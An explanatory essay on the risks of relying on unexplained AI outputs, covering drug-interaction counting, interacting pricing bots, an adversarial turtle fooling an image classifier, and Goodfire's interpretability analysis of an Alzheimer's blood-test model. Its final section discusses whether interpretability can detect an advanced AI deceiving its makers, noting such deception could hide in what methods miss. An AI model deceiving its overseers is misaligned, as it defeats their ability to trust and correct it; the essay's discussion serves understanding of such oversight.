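Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use answers that no one can yet explain. He thinks it would be absurd to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown, but he worries about what happens as these debts accumulate.

One danger is that they interact. If patients may take any two of n drugs together, the number of pairs is

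n × (n − 1) / 2

Ten drugs make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 1,500 make 1,124,250. Doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so Zittrain overstates the growth in pairs when he says that the number of tests has to grow exponentially. He is right if patients may take any number of drugs at once, because there are 1,013 ways to combine two or more of ten drugs and 1,048,555 ways to combine two or more of 20.

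Nobody tests a million pairs of drugs, and partial explanations are one reason they don't have to. Many drugs interact because one of them affects the liver enzyme that breaks down the other, as ketoconazole does with terfenadine. Suppose researchers check each of the 1,500 drugs against seven important enzymes, to find out whether the drug affects the enzyme and whether the enzyme breaks down the drug. That takes

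1,500 × 7 × 2 = 21,000 tests

Researchers can use the results to predict which pairs of drugs are likely to be dangerous. They will miss interactions that happen in ways the tests don't cover, but doubling the number of drugs now only doubles the number of tests.

Counting pairs is less useful for AI systems than for drugs. Any two drugs can meet in a patient's body, but two AI systems affect each other only if the output of one reaches the other, or if both act on the same thing. A hospital with 20 systems that never exchange data and do unrelated jobs doesn't have 190 interactions to check. If every system feeds every other, there are 380 links to check, because each pair has to be checked in both directions. For example, a program that summarises patients' notes might mislead one that suggests doses, without any influence the other way.

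Engineers can list the direct links, but indirect ones are easy to overlook. Suppose an AI alarm prompts doctors to treat sepsis earlier, and more of those patients survive. A second system trained on the hospital's records may then rate the early signs of sepsis as harmless, much as the pneumonia models rated asthma as protective.

Zittrain's best-known example of an interaction is a used book about the genetics of flies. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy from two sellers on Amazon cost more than $1.7 million. One seller kept its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other kept its own at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

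0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

With one round a day, a $100 book would reach $1.7 million in about six weeks.

Neither pricing rule was opaque, so systems can go wrong together even when each is easy to understand. Opacity makes such problems harder to diagnose. Eisen worked out both rules from a few days of prices, which he probably couldn't have done with two neural networks. But people can copy AI systems and run them together thousands of times before connecting them to anything important, which nobody can do with patients.

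Another danger is that people don't notice an error until it has done harm. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle that anyone could recognise, but the pattern on its shell led one of Google's image-recognition systems to classify it as a rifle. The system's good record on ordinary photographs did not reveal this weakness. Zittrain thinks a system with a recognisable theory of what rifles look like would have been harder to fool.

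Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a hypothetical system that learned to diagnose COVID-19 partly from loss of smell. As the virus changed, that symptom could become less common and the system less accurate. Doctors could predict this only if they knew that the system relied on loss of smell. Regular testing would also reveal the problem, but only after the system had begun to miss cases, just as the Navy discovered the problem with its lime juice only after sailors had developed scurvy.

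Zittrain also worries that useful answers reduce the incentive to look for explanations. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks its record probably justifies believing its next prediction. A biologist who only needs a protein's shape no longer has to wait for a theory of how proteins fold. Companies own much of the data and may be content without a theory, and Zittrain fears that universities will choose research that attracts funding.

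This worry has a commercial version. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who says a mysterious black box sells, whereas nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their heads.

The history of medicine is more encouraging. Vane studied how aspirin works long after it had become a commercial success, and researchers still debate how metformin works, partly because understanding a drug's mechanism can lead to better drugs. AI companies have some similar incentives. Amodei points out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain, and says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. These incentives are strongest where a customer or regulator demands an explanation, so they may do little to encourage research into systems that people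 are happy to use without one.

Zittrain proposes keeping a public record of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can investigate the most dangerous ones first. He sees no need, for example, to explain why an AI system's pizza recipe tastes good.

### A debt partly repaid

Prima Mente, a company that uses AI to study brain diseases, built a model called Pleiades that can detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The model processes these fragments and their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. The trade magazine GEN reported that the model had an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and that 15 sites in the UK were using it in a clinical study.

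The people who built Pleiades couldn't say which signals it was using, according to *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* by Goodfire, the interpretability company they brought in to find out. They needed to narrow down thousands of possible signals, too many to test in the laboratory, before they could seek FDA approval.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, gives the full account. The researchers first trained small formulas, called probes, on the model's internal numbers. The probes recovered each fragment's methylation and length, which showed that the information was there but not that the model used it. The researchers then separated the model's activity into simpler features, much as Anthropic did with Claude, and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features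 accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

Next, they tested whether fragment length could identify Alzheimer's patients without the large model. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 possible signals. With blood from only 81 people, about half of whom had the disease, many signals would look promising by luck, so they repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings of the data and kept the 11 signals that were selected at least 90 times. They used these in a logistic regression, the kind of simple formula that the pneumonia researchers chose, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, they built similar formulas from methylation and from the types of cell that the DNA came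 from.

| Signals in the formula | Score (0.5 is guessing) | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The combined formula scored only 0.51 on a set of data about Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

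With 25 people, the results are so uncertain that fragment length could be an excellent signal or hardly better than guessing. Its uncertainty range also overlaps so much with methylation's that methylation might be just as good. The lengths might also reflect how staff handled the blood, since white cells that break open in a test tube release long pieces of DNA. The researchers tried to reduce such effects by ranking the measurements within each person's sample, but they acknowledge that something other than the disease could explain the pattern. Goodfire sells this kind of analysis, and its customer story describes the signals as still "undergoing experimental validation", with a publication to follow.

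The idea also appears outside Goodfire's work. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of research on DNA fragments, lists neurodegenerative diseases among the conditions for which the fragments might be useful.

A rival blood test shows how much more evidence is possible. WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) describes PrecivityAD2, which measures forms of amyloid and tau, two proteins long linked to the disease. Researchers knew what this test measured but still had to find out whether it helped. The Alzheimer’s Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026) reports interim results from 1,310 Swedish patients. Family doctors who saw the test results were correct about 90% of the time, almost as often as specialists.

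Goodfire therefore has good evidence about what Pleiades relies on, but much weaker evidence that fragment length is a reliable sign of Alzheimer's. It has no explanation for why the disease would change the length of DNA fragments, which is a question about biology, much like the one about lithium.

### How much explanation do people need?

Some interpretability researchers doubt that anyone will fully explain a large network. In May 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that interpretability research was unlikely to show reliably that a very advanced AI system wasn't deceiving people. The methods leave out part of what a network does, and the deception could be in that part. He still thought the research worthwhile as one safeguard among several. By the end of the year his team had shifted from trying to work out everything inside a network to narrower problems on which it could measure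 progress.

One reason was that the team got a disappointing result when it tested whether features like those found in Claude would help detect users who wanted a model's help to do harm. A simple probe trained directly on the model's internal numbers did better than the features. A probe can flag a harmful request without anyone knowing how the model recognises it, much as a thermometer can reveal a fever without showing what caused it.

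This is good evidence that people don't need a full explanation to detect a danger they already know about. But to train a probe, researchers need examples of what they are looking for, and they have few real examples of an advanced model deceiving its makers. Amodei thinks looking inside a model matters most for detecting deception. He compares testing for deception by talking to the model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

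Amodei's goal also falls short of a complete explanation. Anthropic aims to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, and he compares the method he wants to an MRI scan. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how to explain the brain. Nanda and Amodei mainly disagree about how far to trust a scan that finds no problems.

Been Kim, another researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to teach people some of what a network has learned. She and her colleagues had chess grandmasters solve puzzles based on the play of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Newsroom America reports that the players got better at the puzzles and, judging by their comments, seemed to grasp some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it was hard to tell how completely.

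Partial knowledge can be useful in a clinic too. If Pleiades relies on the length of DNA fragments, hospitals that use it should take particular care to store all blood samples the same way, even if nobody ever explains the rest of the model.
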